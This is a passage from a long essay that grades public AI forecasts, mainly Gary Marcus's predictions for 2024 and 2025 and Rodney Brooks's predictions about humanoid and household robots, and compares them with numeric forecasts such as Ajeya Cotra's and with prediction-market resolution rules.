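The market's estimate had probably fallen somewhat by the time of the March tweet. Another participant remembered seeing a median of December 2024 in May, or roughly even odds of a release that year. Later in the year, but before October, Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* put the chance at 23%. "No GPT-5 this year" was therefore the less likely outcome by the market's estimate in January, and perhaps still slightly so in March. Marcus deserves credit for disagreeing, since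 someone who had adopted the January figure of 76% would have had a squared error of 0.76² = 0.58 on that question, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

He had made the prediction easier to fulfill, though, by adding "or disappointing". Suppose that in January a forecaster accepted the market's 76% and thought a GPT-5 had a 40% chance of disappointing people. Adding those words would then raise the prediction's chance of coming true from 24% to about 54% (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.4).

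#### Prices and moats

At the end of 2023, OpenAI charged $30 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of input to GPT-4. According to Willison, a year later the more capable GPT-4o cost $2.50 and a small version of it cost $0.15, while OpenAI's most expensive model, o1, cost $30. lhl gave the prediction of a price war half a point because prices had fallen steadily rather than in a frenzy, and had hardly moved for the best models. One commenter thought the prediction was false because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month, and was told that $20 now bought something far better. The dispute is only about how fast and how widely prices have to fall to count as a war.

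The graders also agreed on most of the facts about moats. Many companies had caught up with GPT-4, so no one had a secret technique that others couldn't copy. But Habryka noticed that the leading companies had stayed the same for years, and lhl thought that keeping up took capital, distribution and enormous computing power. Marcus was right if he meant a "technical" moat, a word he added in his 2025 list, but half a point is fairer if he meant any kind of moat.

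All the graders who reached the hallucinations item accepted it. Zvi remarked that this and the price wars were "not the boldest of predictions".

#### Adoption

The prediction "modest lasting corporate adoption" can mean that adoption will be modest but lasting, or that only a modest part of it will last. Habryka read it the first way and admitted that Marcus had a better case on the second. On the second reading, both men graded too early, because nobody can tell at the end of a year which projects will last.

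They also measured adoption differently, Habryka by how fast it was growing and Marcus by how many companies had got past the trial stage. One commenter supported Habryka with survey figures. The consultancy Bain found that the average number of AI uses in production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024, and a Census Bureau survey showed business adoption growing by 78% a year. The Bain figure addresses Marcus's point about trials, because it counts uses in production. But fast growth from a low level can still leave adoption modest. If 5% of companies use a technology and that share grows by 78%, it is still under 9%.

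Marcus had predicted modest adoption. In his own review, he defended the prediction by saying that adoption was "far more limited than most people expected". That may be true, but adoption can fall short of very high expectations without being modest, so changing the comparison made the item harder to judge.

#### Profits

The main question here is whether Nvidia counts. Marcus had a good answer to Habryka, because he had consistently left chip makers out. In the November 2024 passage, he treated the cost of chips as the reason profits would be elusive, and mentioned Nvidia separately as a company that might suffer when the bubble burst. His January review explicitly excluded hardware companies, months before the audit. The tweet didn't, but even a commenter who rejected his other complaints thought it clear that he hadn't meant companies like Nvidia.

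Even without Nvidia, the prediction as Marcus wrote it was wrong. He expected modest profits split 7 to 10 ways, but according to the same January review, most of the companies involved had lost money. He was right that selling language models would be a poor business in 2024, though if anything he underestimated how poor.

### A version both sides could grade

One commenter tried to repair the second prediction. In the new version, nobody would release a system in 2024 that, because of larger-scale training, improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. This settles how to count reasoning models, but two graders could still disagree about how large an improvement was.

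People who run prediction markets have to solve this problem before they take bets, and they have found that even the verb matters. A commenter on Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* pointed out that Kalshi's question for 2024 was whether GPT-5 had been "created", while Polymarket's was whether OpenAI had announced its completion. Marcus and Habryka disagreed about o3 in much the same way. Marcus gave it only an asterisk because OpenAI hadn't released it, while Habryka counted it because OpenAI had finished training it.

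Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* defines release by whether people in at least four of nine named countries can use the model, and excludes smaller versions. Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* has a rule for what happens if OpenAI abandons the name. With conditions like these, Marcus could have written:

> There is a 75% probability that OpenAI will not release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. GPT-5 counts as released if anyone willing to pay can use the full-sized model in the United States. A model with another name counts only if OpenAI says it is the one it had planned to call GPT-5.

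Habryka would have had to mark this correct, since he never disputed that there was no GPT-5 in 2024, and Marcus would have got the credit he felt he was denied. Marcus's squared error would have been (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the market in January.

This version, however, does not cover whether there was a massive advance. That would need a second prediction, with a test and a score named beforehand. For example, if he had predicted that no model released in 2024 would double GPT-4's score on LiveCodeBench, o1 would have proved him wrong in September.

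After the audit, Marcus published nine predictions for 2029. Zvi found most of them ambiguous too, including one that profit margins on language models will be "slim", which gives no figure. The clearest is that driverless taxis will serve fewer than half of the world's cities with more than 100,000 people. Someone opened a Manifold market on the nine predictions. They called Marcus's grading of his 2024 list "somewhat debatable" and decided to settle the bets by general consensus instead of his verdicts.

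## 2025: twenty-five predictions at three levels of confidence

*25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) is much longer than the seven phrases of Marcus's 2024 tweet, and most of its items are full sentences. Marcus sorted them by confidence, with 17 at high, six at medium and two at low.

The last column gives each prediction's grade as of the end of the year. "Clear" means the prediction came true on any fair reading. "Arguable" means only part of it came true, or the verdict depends on a disputed word. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's.

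| Subject | Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and technical progress | No AGI | High | Clear |
| | No system solves more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | High | Clear |
| | Three earlier predictions about OpenAI's o3 hold up | High | Clear |
| | Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | Arguable |
| | There could still be no "GPT-5 level" model | Low | Arguable |
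| Reliability | Unreliability continues to haunt generative AI | High | Clear |
| | So do hallucinations | High | Clear |
| | So do reasoning errors | High | Clear |
| | OpenAI's video generator Sora still has trouble with physics | Medium | Clear |
| Agents and products | Agents get endless hype but are far from reliable | High | Clear |
| | OpenAI shows products long before they are solid and widely available | High | Arguable |
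| Economics | Profits from AI models are modest or nonexistent | High | Clear |
| | Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | High | Clear |
| | Nobody has a technical moat, and systems converge | Medium | Arguable |
| | Few companies or consumers adopt o3 widely | Medium | Arguable |
| | Companies experiment, but full-scale adoption stays tentative | Medium | Arguable |
| | Valuations could start to fall | Medium | Failed |
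| Law and security | Little US regulation, and much of the world looks to Europe | High | Arguable |
| | AI safety institutes have little legal authority | High | Clear |
| | Copyright lawsuits continue | High | Clear |
| | There may be a large cyberattack in which AI plays an important part | Low | Clear |
| Robots and cars | Humanoid robots get hype but stay far from a capable household helper | High | Clear |
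| | Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West | High | Arguable |
| Jobs | AI replaces few if any radiologists | High | Clear |
| | AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5% | High | Clear |

In twenty-two of these predictions, Marcus said that something would go on much as before or that nothing dramatic would happen. He predicted a real change in only three: falling valuations, the rise of neurosymbolic AI and the cyberattack. He put none of them at high confidence.

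Part of Marcus's 2025 forecast about o3 had already come true in 2024. An hour before OpenAI demonstrated the model in December 2024, he posted three predictions about it. One was that it would amaze people, and another concerned how widely it could be relied on. The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus (2024) wrote that people "were certainly amazed" and wagered that o3 would at best prove reliable for some kinds of problem and not others.

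### Sixteen of seventeen

In December 2025 Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He didn't name the miss, and doesn't seem to have since. He gave no count for the other eight, so his score on the whole list could be anything from 16 out of 25 (64%) to 24 out of 25 (96%).

He did comment on a few of the eight. He wrote that nobody had much of a technical moat and that neurosymbolic AI was "starting to rise", which is much weaker than "much more prominent". He didn't say whether the neurosymbolic prediction was a hit.

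Without the missing count for the medium- and low-confidence predictions, readers can't tell whether Marcus knew which of his predictions were less certain, which was the point of having three levels. If "high confidence" means 95%, a forecaster should expect about 0.85 misses in 17 predictions, so one miss is about right. But if a forecaster was right 95% of the time at every level, his labels didn't separate the safer predictions from the riskier ones.

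Other forecasters do publish reasons for their grades. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, marks each of its own predictions as a hit, a partial hit or a miss and explains why, so readers who disagree with a grade can dispute the reasoning. It had predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, and recorded a miss because investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

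Three of Marcus's high-confidence items are open enough to dispute that any of them could be the unnamed miss:

- **Regulation.** The United States had little regulation of generative AI, as he predicted. His claim about Europe is harder to defend. According to the State of AI Report, the European Commission was phasing in its AI Act and relying first on a voluntary code, which made Europe a less obvious model for anyone else.
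- **Early previews.** OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April, which fits. But it gave GPT-5 to ordinary users, including people who pay nothing, on the day it presented the model.
- **Driverless cars.** "Mainly in the West" is doubtful, since Baidu was also running driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

All three could pass or fail depending on how strict the grader is. His self-grade of 16 out of 17 is therefore fair, and much closer to what an outsider would give than his "7/7" for 2024 was.

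### Errors and agents

The predictions about errors easily came true. Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* (2025) collected embarrassing mistakes and left out deliberate misuse. Marcus noted that GPT-5 hadn't solved hallucinations and that no one else had either.

His prediction about agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, was more impressive because powerful people were saying the opposite. Early in 2025, Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, had talked of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded that no such revolution had happened. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

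Newport made an exception for programming, where agents such as Claude Code had caught on. Marcus had also made an exception, but only for "very narrow use cases", and programming is broader than that. Still, his phrase "far from reliable" remained true of long programming jobs. At the end of the year, the best measured model could finish about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert around five hours. This was remarkable progress, but the model still failed too often to be called reliable on tasks of that length.

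### Revenue, losses and valuations

Marcus was right about profits. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* described OpenAI as valued at half a trillion dollars while losing billions every month.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* put the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, about 4.8 times the figure a year earlier. A nearly fivefold increase in customers' spending doesn't look "tentative", but the total includes individuals' subscriptions and doesn't show how many companies had got past the trial stage.

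Marcus had said that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations started to fall, but by the half-trillion figure, OpenAI's had more than tripled since its funding round in late 2024. Strictly speaking, a prediction worded that way can't fail, but it shouldn't count as a success when valuations rose. He had been early on this subject before. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* quoted him as saying that generative AI would "soon flame out" and, a year before that, that it could come to "a fairly swift end" at the valuations of the time.

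He doubted o3 because of its price, but that reason soon weakened. In June, Willison (2025) reported a large price cut, which OpenAI credited to engineers who had made the model cheaper to run. Two months later, GPT-5 replaced o3 in ChatGPT, so o3 never had a full year to win or lose customers.

He was mostly right about technical moats. The State of AI Report said that R1, a free model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, beat OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI (2026) found that Chinese models like R1 were approaching the performance of American models released only months earlier. The prediction's accuracy is arguable because he also said some European systems would reach roughly the same level, and none clearly did.

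### GPT-5, neurosymbolic AI and a cyberattack

After the quarrel over what "no GPT-5" had meant in 2024, the new list at least defined its term. A "GPT-5 level" model meant a huge leap forward across the board, as judged by "community consensus", regardless of what OpenAI called its products.

Marcus probably passes the consensus test. He found GPT-5 underwhelming when it came out in August, and so did many people who don't share his views. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), which also made fun of Marcus, mentioned in passing that the year's new models had underwhelmed.

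He had also suggested that the models that came instead might be very good where companies could generate practice problems automatically, but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. The second part looks wrong, since the best score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. Progress in 2025 came from many releases, so GPT-5 could disappoint people even though AI improved a great deal that year.

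The prediction about neurosymbolic AI is hard to grade because people disagree about what counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It reasoned in ordinary language, whereas the DeepMind systems that earned silver the year before used formal, rule-based proof software. In this famous case, the field moved away from the hybrid that Marcus favours. But chatbots also began to routinely write and run small programs to answer questions, which he can reasonably call a hybrid.

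The cyberattack prediction is Marcus's most interesting success. He had low confidence in it, and it is the only one on his list that required AI to be dangerously capable. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, so someone who measures an attack by its damage might not call this one large, but AI clearly played an important part in it.

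### The score by level of confidence

| Confidence | Clear | Arguable | Failed | Share correct, counting "arguable" as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 3 | 0 | 91% |
| Medium | 1 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 1 | 80% |

Two low-confidence items are too few to mean anything. But the drop from 91% to 50% suggests that Marcus knew which of his predictions were shaky. If he had graded all 25, he could have shown this himself, which would have been better evidence of skill than a score of 16 out of 17.

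The baseline forecast "nothing much will change", applied to the same 25 subjects, would have matched Marcus's total of 16 clear, eight arguable and one failed. It is the same as his forecast on 22 of them. Of the other three, it does better on valuations, worse on the cyberattack and equally well on neurosymbolic AI, where both are "arguable".

A tie with that rule deserves more credit on some subjects than on others. It deserves little on copyright lawsuits, because nobody of note was predicting an end to them. AGI falls in between, because Marcus was contradicting Musk, but few informed people agreed with Musk. Epoch AI described a survey of 421 forecasters, most of them early in their AI careers and unusually worried about AI. Even in that group, only half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

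### Beside the optimists

Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, checked a dozen forecasts about 2025 by various people, including one of Marcus's. These are some of her grades:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Taylor's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
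| Miles Brundage | AI will become able to cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths | Likely false |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem | False |
| Gary Marcus | No system will solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | Correct |

Marcus's prediction was the only one of the twelve that Taylor marked correct without qualification. She thought AI could perhaps manage the reading comprehension task, but not four of the ten tasks.

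This is a good result for him, with two reservations. Taylor collected predictions she came across, and she warned that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect AI to be impressive. She also graded only one of his 25 predictions. If she had picked the one about valuations, his result would have been no better than the others'.

The prediction was also fairly safe. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the bet, which covers these tasks and doesn't end until 2027.

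Her grade for McLau is unfair, and the same grading would be unfair to anyone who forecasts with probabilities. A 60% forecast isn't false when the event fails to happen, and it should lower the forecaster's score much less than a confident "yes" would.

AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the most prominent public predictions, had much the same result. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal was correct. The incorrect ones included Musk's and Amodei's forecasts and a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Because the site selects for prominence, it will mostly include predictions that promise a lot.

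By contrast, Kelsey Piper (2025) reviewed predictions for 2025 in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* and was struck by how badly those based on "vibes" had done. She thinks people who hate AI tend to assume that it must also be incompetent or useless, which makes them bad at predicting it.

Musk did not grade his own predictions. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus pointed out that Musk had in effect moved the date by two years, and said he had offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and received no answer.

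### A forecaster who used numbers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, entered the survey that Epoch AI described and came third out of 421. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a few weeks before Marcus published his list, and reviewed them a year later. The questions asked for quantities, so everyone could see who had been wrong, in which direction and by how much:

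| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
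| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Cotra found that she had somewhat overestimated progress on nearly all the benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their models, except FrontierMath. She had greatly underestimated revenue, expecting about $17 billion. She noticed that her errors were the reverse of the usual advice that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

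She could trace the error only because she had written down a number. Part of it probably came from the survey's starting figure for revenue, about $4.5 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Her forecast had multiplied the starting figure by 3.8. Applying the same multiplier to $6.4 billion gives roughly $24 billion, which is still too low but not disastrously so.

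Only two of Marcus's 25 predictions contain a figure, the ones about the four tasks and 10% of the workforce. He predicted modest profits but didn't mention revenue, so revenue growth, the year's biggest surprise for the people in the survey, had no effect on his score.

Some of the most excitable optimists also did better than him on this point. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI transforms the world within a few years, included enough figures for its own team to check its predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

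For 2026 Cotra added probabilities. She named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones she put at about 20%. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first group and one of the second. Within two months she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed all ten tasks and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

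### What "continue to haunt" would need

Marcus predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would each "continue to haunt generative AI". A single bad answer, even on 31 December, would arguably have made each of these three predictions true. The comments under his list already include an example, from a reader who complained that Microsoft's shopping chatbot gave false information about a Microsoft product.

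The word "haunt" could mean that errors still occur, that they are still common, or that they still stop people from using AI for serious work. Indicator's 35 failures prove that errors still occur, but not that they are common, because nobody knows how many million correct answers AI also gave.

To be testable, the prediction would need a named system, a fixed set of questions, an error rate, a judge and a probability. Marcus could have written:

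> There is a 90% probability that the default version of ChatGPT on 31 December 2025, with web search on, will give a false answer to at least 5% of 1,000 factual questions that an outside group chose in advance.

A thousand questions would be enough for most purposes. If the true error rate were 5%, sampling error would typically move the result by about 0.7 percentage points, since √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1000) ≈ 0.007. Choosing the 5% threshold is harder, because Marcus would have to pick an error rate that he expected AI to exceed and an optimist expected it to stay below. Otherwise, they could both be right.

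One of his readers showed how little the original wording rules out by rewriting the list as an enthusiast might. "Less than 10% of the work force" became "possibly even up to 10%", and "no AGI this year" became a claim that AGI could arrive as soon as 2026. The prediction about neurosymbolic AI needed no changes. The rewrite is a little unfair, since "could" claims less than "will". But an upper limit allows any lower figure, and another reader pointed out that losing even 5% of jobs in one year would be massive.

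Even a prediction with a figure needs an agreed way of measuring it. A third reader mentioned an article from the staffing company Adecco that said 13% of workers reported they had lost their jobs because of AI in 2024, but distrusted it because it gave no source. If a judge had accepted a similar figure for 2025, Marcus's safest-looking prediction about jobs would have failed.

AI companies' predictions can also be vague. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction but called for more precision, with intermediate steps that people could check sooner. The post then gave its own definition and put the chance at around 6%.

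Taylor's review includes one of her own skeptical predictions, which is of the more useful kind. In 2023 she published a word puzzle requiring a sequence of exactly 20 words with certain repetitions. She wouldn't have been surprised if AI solved that exact puzzle by 2025, but she expected it to fail at something similar that people find easy. She marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated the progress of language models, especially those that reason at length.

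## 2025–2026: humanoid robots, robot hands and robots in the home

Marcus relies on Brooks for his predictions about household robots, and Brooks has been making such predictions since 2018. Brooks set these dates for machines that do physical work around people:

| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 |
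| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | NET 2028 |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle into a house and puts it inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 |

Brooks added "I hope!" to 2040, the only BY date in the table. The 2018 list also predicts an AI system with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030. Brooks said that explaining this would take a whole new blog post, so the prediction is hard for anyone else to grade.

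None of these predictions is about humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs. By 2025 investors had put billions of dollars into them. That March, Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of robot hands in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

"Pathetic" is vague enough that many outcomes would fit the prediction. Brooks explained in January 2026 that deployed hands could improve markedly in ten years and still deserve the word. The new prediction also does not fit easily with the old one. If "dexterous" means comparable to a human hand, Brooks now expects such a hand only in the last few years before 2040. If it means something less, a hand could meet the old prediction and still count as pathetic under the new one.

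### What the cameras miss

In September 2025, Brooks set out his reasons for doubting that today's humanoid robots will learn dexterity in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He has a stake in the question because his company, Robust.AI, works on wheeled robots. Investors had asked him why it did so when, they said, everyone knew that humanoids would take over most jobs within two years.

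Brooks starts from the companies' promise that a humanoid will take over a person's job without anyone rearranging the workplace. To do that, it has to handle objects about as well as a person does. Researchers have been working on this since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm stack blocks. Yet most industrial robots still grip things with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, or with suction cups. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for factory work.

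Companies hope machine learning will enable humanoid robots to do physical tasks. Figure trains its humanoids on first-person video of people doing chores. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. In another common method, a person steers a robot through a short task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings.

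Brooks thinks this is the wrong data. Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, pointed out that the person steering the robot feels no force at its wrists, has no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses that the robots' movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel, which takes little force, but not for finding one object among several in the inside pocket of a bag, which people do by feel. Video contains even less information, since it shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

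People rely on many touch sensors to handle objects. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Swedish researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed with an anaesthetic, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match and took about four times as long.

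The experiment is good evidence that people depend on touch, but weaker evidence that robots need it. The woman had a lifetime of practice with touch and almost none without it, and she still lit the match. A commenter similarly argued that an algorithm could learn the same tasks from different sensors. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that Stenger is a law clerk, and that videos show a level of dexterity very different from what factory work or nursing requires. His reply answers the claim that robots without touch could do everything people do, but a robot could be useful while doing much less than that.

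The optimists also have a precedent, because neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data. Brooks argues that engineers first had to put the data into a suitable form each time:

- **Speech.** Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs, and speech systems start from similar processing.
- **Images.** The networks copy a structure found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, which lets them recognise a cat in any corner of a picture.
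- **Text.** Software breaks the words into tokens and gives each one a position that reflects how people use it.

Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, sending and playing back touch, so engineers don't know what form the data should take.

One reader replied that skeptics had made a similar argument about language, saying that a machine could never master words without experience of the things they refer to. Language models then mastered words without that experience, a result that Brooks admits in the essay astonished him. The objection is a good one, especially since he had repeatedly underrated those models. But the same reader pointed out that the internet already contained the training text for language models, while nobody has a similar collection of data on hand movements.

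Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a robot uses trial and error to learn a rule for choosing its next movement from its current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan, such as taking out a match, turning it round and striking it, and to use touch to adjust each step. If so, a robot has to learn both how to plan and how touch should change the plan.

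He points to a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT as a step towards better data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, and controls the robot's fingers by moving their own. The robot hand records what it touches while the person feels some of the force at the joints.

### How a fall gets worse with size

Brooks also objects that humanoids fall over. A person's legs are springy, and the tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next. Today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors, which add energy whenever the robot starts to tip. If the robot recovers, its legs release that energy against the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, its metal legs swing freely with that energy and can hit anyone nearby hard.

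Small humanoids seem safe enough, but the danger grows quickly with size. Multiplying every length of a robot by s multiplies its volume and mass by s³. A robot 50% taller has 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times the mass, and one twice as tall has eight times. Brooks concludes that the motors of the robot twice as tall must supply at least eight times the energy. The figure may be higher, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, s², so a bigger robot needs proportionally thicker legs.

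The energy released in a fall grows even faster with size. It equals mass times gravity times the height the body drops, so it grows by s³ × s = s⁴. Chinese company Unitree's H2 humanoid is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall to the floor releases about 70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules. An exact half-size copy would weigh just under 9 kilograms and release about 39 joules, a sixteenth as much.

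Many companies have responded by building lightweight robots. Brooks points out that these can't carry much, let alone hold up an elderly person. An emergency stop doesn't solve the problem either, because cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall on someone. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot, though a profile in the Deccan Herald gave his limit as three feet.

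A commenter who evidently works at Agility Robotics, an American humanoid company, disagreed. Older versions of Agility's robot, Digit, had fibreglass springs, and the commenter wrote that the company could now get the same springiness from motors and control software. The commenter also called Agility's plan to have a robot that could safely work beside people in industry within 24 months "a conservative timeline". Brooks answered, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not."

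The 24 months end in September 2027. Agility's next model, Digit 5, should be able to work outside fenced-off areas, according to The Rundown AI. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility has built about ten and plans general sales for the end of 2027. Brooks's prediction that walking humanoids will stay unsafe runs through 2035, so its first serious test could come eight years early. He made an exception for "new types of mechanical systems" but hasn't said what would count as one. If regulators approve Digit 5 for work among people, he will be wrong unless its legs qualify for that exception.

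### Twenty thousand robots, a few thousand at work

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. That was too strong, because the humanoid Digit has been moving totes (plastic warehouse bins) for a paying customer, the logistics company GXO, at a site in Georgia since 2024.

Humanoid robots still do very little work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025. He estimated that only a few thousand of them were doing work and that people had bought most of the rest for entertainment.

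Agility is the best documented case because it listed on the stock market in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) puts the company's 2025 net sales at $1.8 million. GeekWire reported operating expenses of about $111 million for the same year. In the first half of 2026, Agility took in $174,362 and sold no robots.

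Its announcements look more impressive than the details behind them:

| Announcement | Detail |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 totes moved for GXO | Agility lists three robots there. Over two years, this is about 140 totes a day for the whole site |
| Nine customer sites | Most have only a few robots. Agility counts eight at the manufacturer Schaeffler, which itself says three |
| More than $300 million in committed orders | One customer with ties to Agility ordered 1,000 robots, subject to milestones |
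| About 98% accuracy at GXO | This counts only the time when a robot is "on-task" |

Nexithon Technologies noted that no one publishes how many totes a robot moves in an hour or how often a person has to help. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Digit is cheaper than a worker. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said that the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. Still, GXO is expanding their use to two more sites in early 2027, which suggests that it finds them useful.

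Results from China are better on speed. A robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, and cut the time for making a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. This is real factory work, but one trial on one part is weak evidence that the companies can deliver the general-purpose worker they promise. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, estimates that China will ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. She expects half of the demand to come from factories and a fifth from exhibitions and demonstrations.

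Even growth at that rate would not meet the boldest promises. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who said that the robots would be in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. If worldwide installations were 20,000 in 2025 and tripled each year after that, the total by the end of 2030 would be about 7.3 million, just over half the number needed for American homes alone.

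Brooks expects the word "humanoid" to change its meaning, as "self-driving" did. He wrote in 2025 that within fifteen years there will be plenty of so-called humanoids, but they will have wheels, simple grippers and one to three arms. This could cause another argument about definitions, with companies saying that humanoids succeeded and Brooks saying that the ones he criticised failed. But he has described this change in advance, which he didn't do for driverless taxis.

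### The operator in the headset

NEO, from the company 1X, is the most advanced attempt to sell a humanoid robot to households. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X says NEO can now generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios" using a model of how the world behaves.

Evidence from outside 1X is much less encouraging. DroneXL (2025) reported that in tests that October, NEO took five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher and two minutes to fold a sweater. 1X's head, Bernt Børnich, said that people controlling the robot remotely would do much of the work at first. Owners book these sessions in an app and can mark parts of the home as off limits.

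Crowe (2025) reported in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* having seen no humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. For example, nobody had shown a robot doing every step of the laundry: emptying the pockets, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away.

A year later this had not changed much. In July 2026, Mielnik expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators steering it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In October, Компьютерра described it as on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*). A rival start-up, Tuesday Labs, is taking deposits for a $20,000 home robot that it doesn't plan to deliver before 2028.

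Videos are a poor guide to what the robots can do alone. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of the makers' own videos that October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing autonomous action, one was partly labelled, and five had no label. Token Runner couldn't check the last. A missing label doesn't prove that someone was steering, but a company whose robot worked alone would have good reason to say so.

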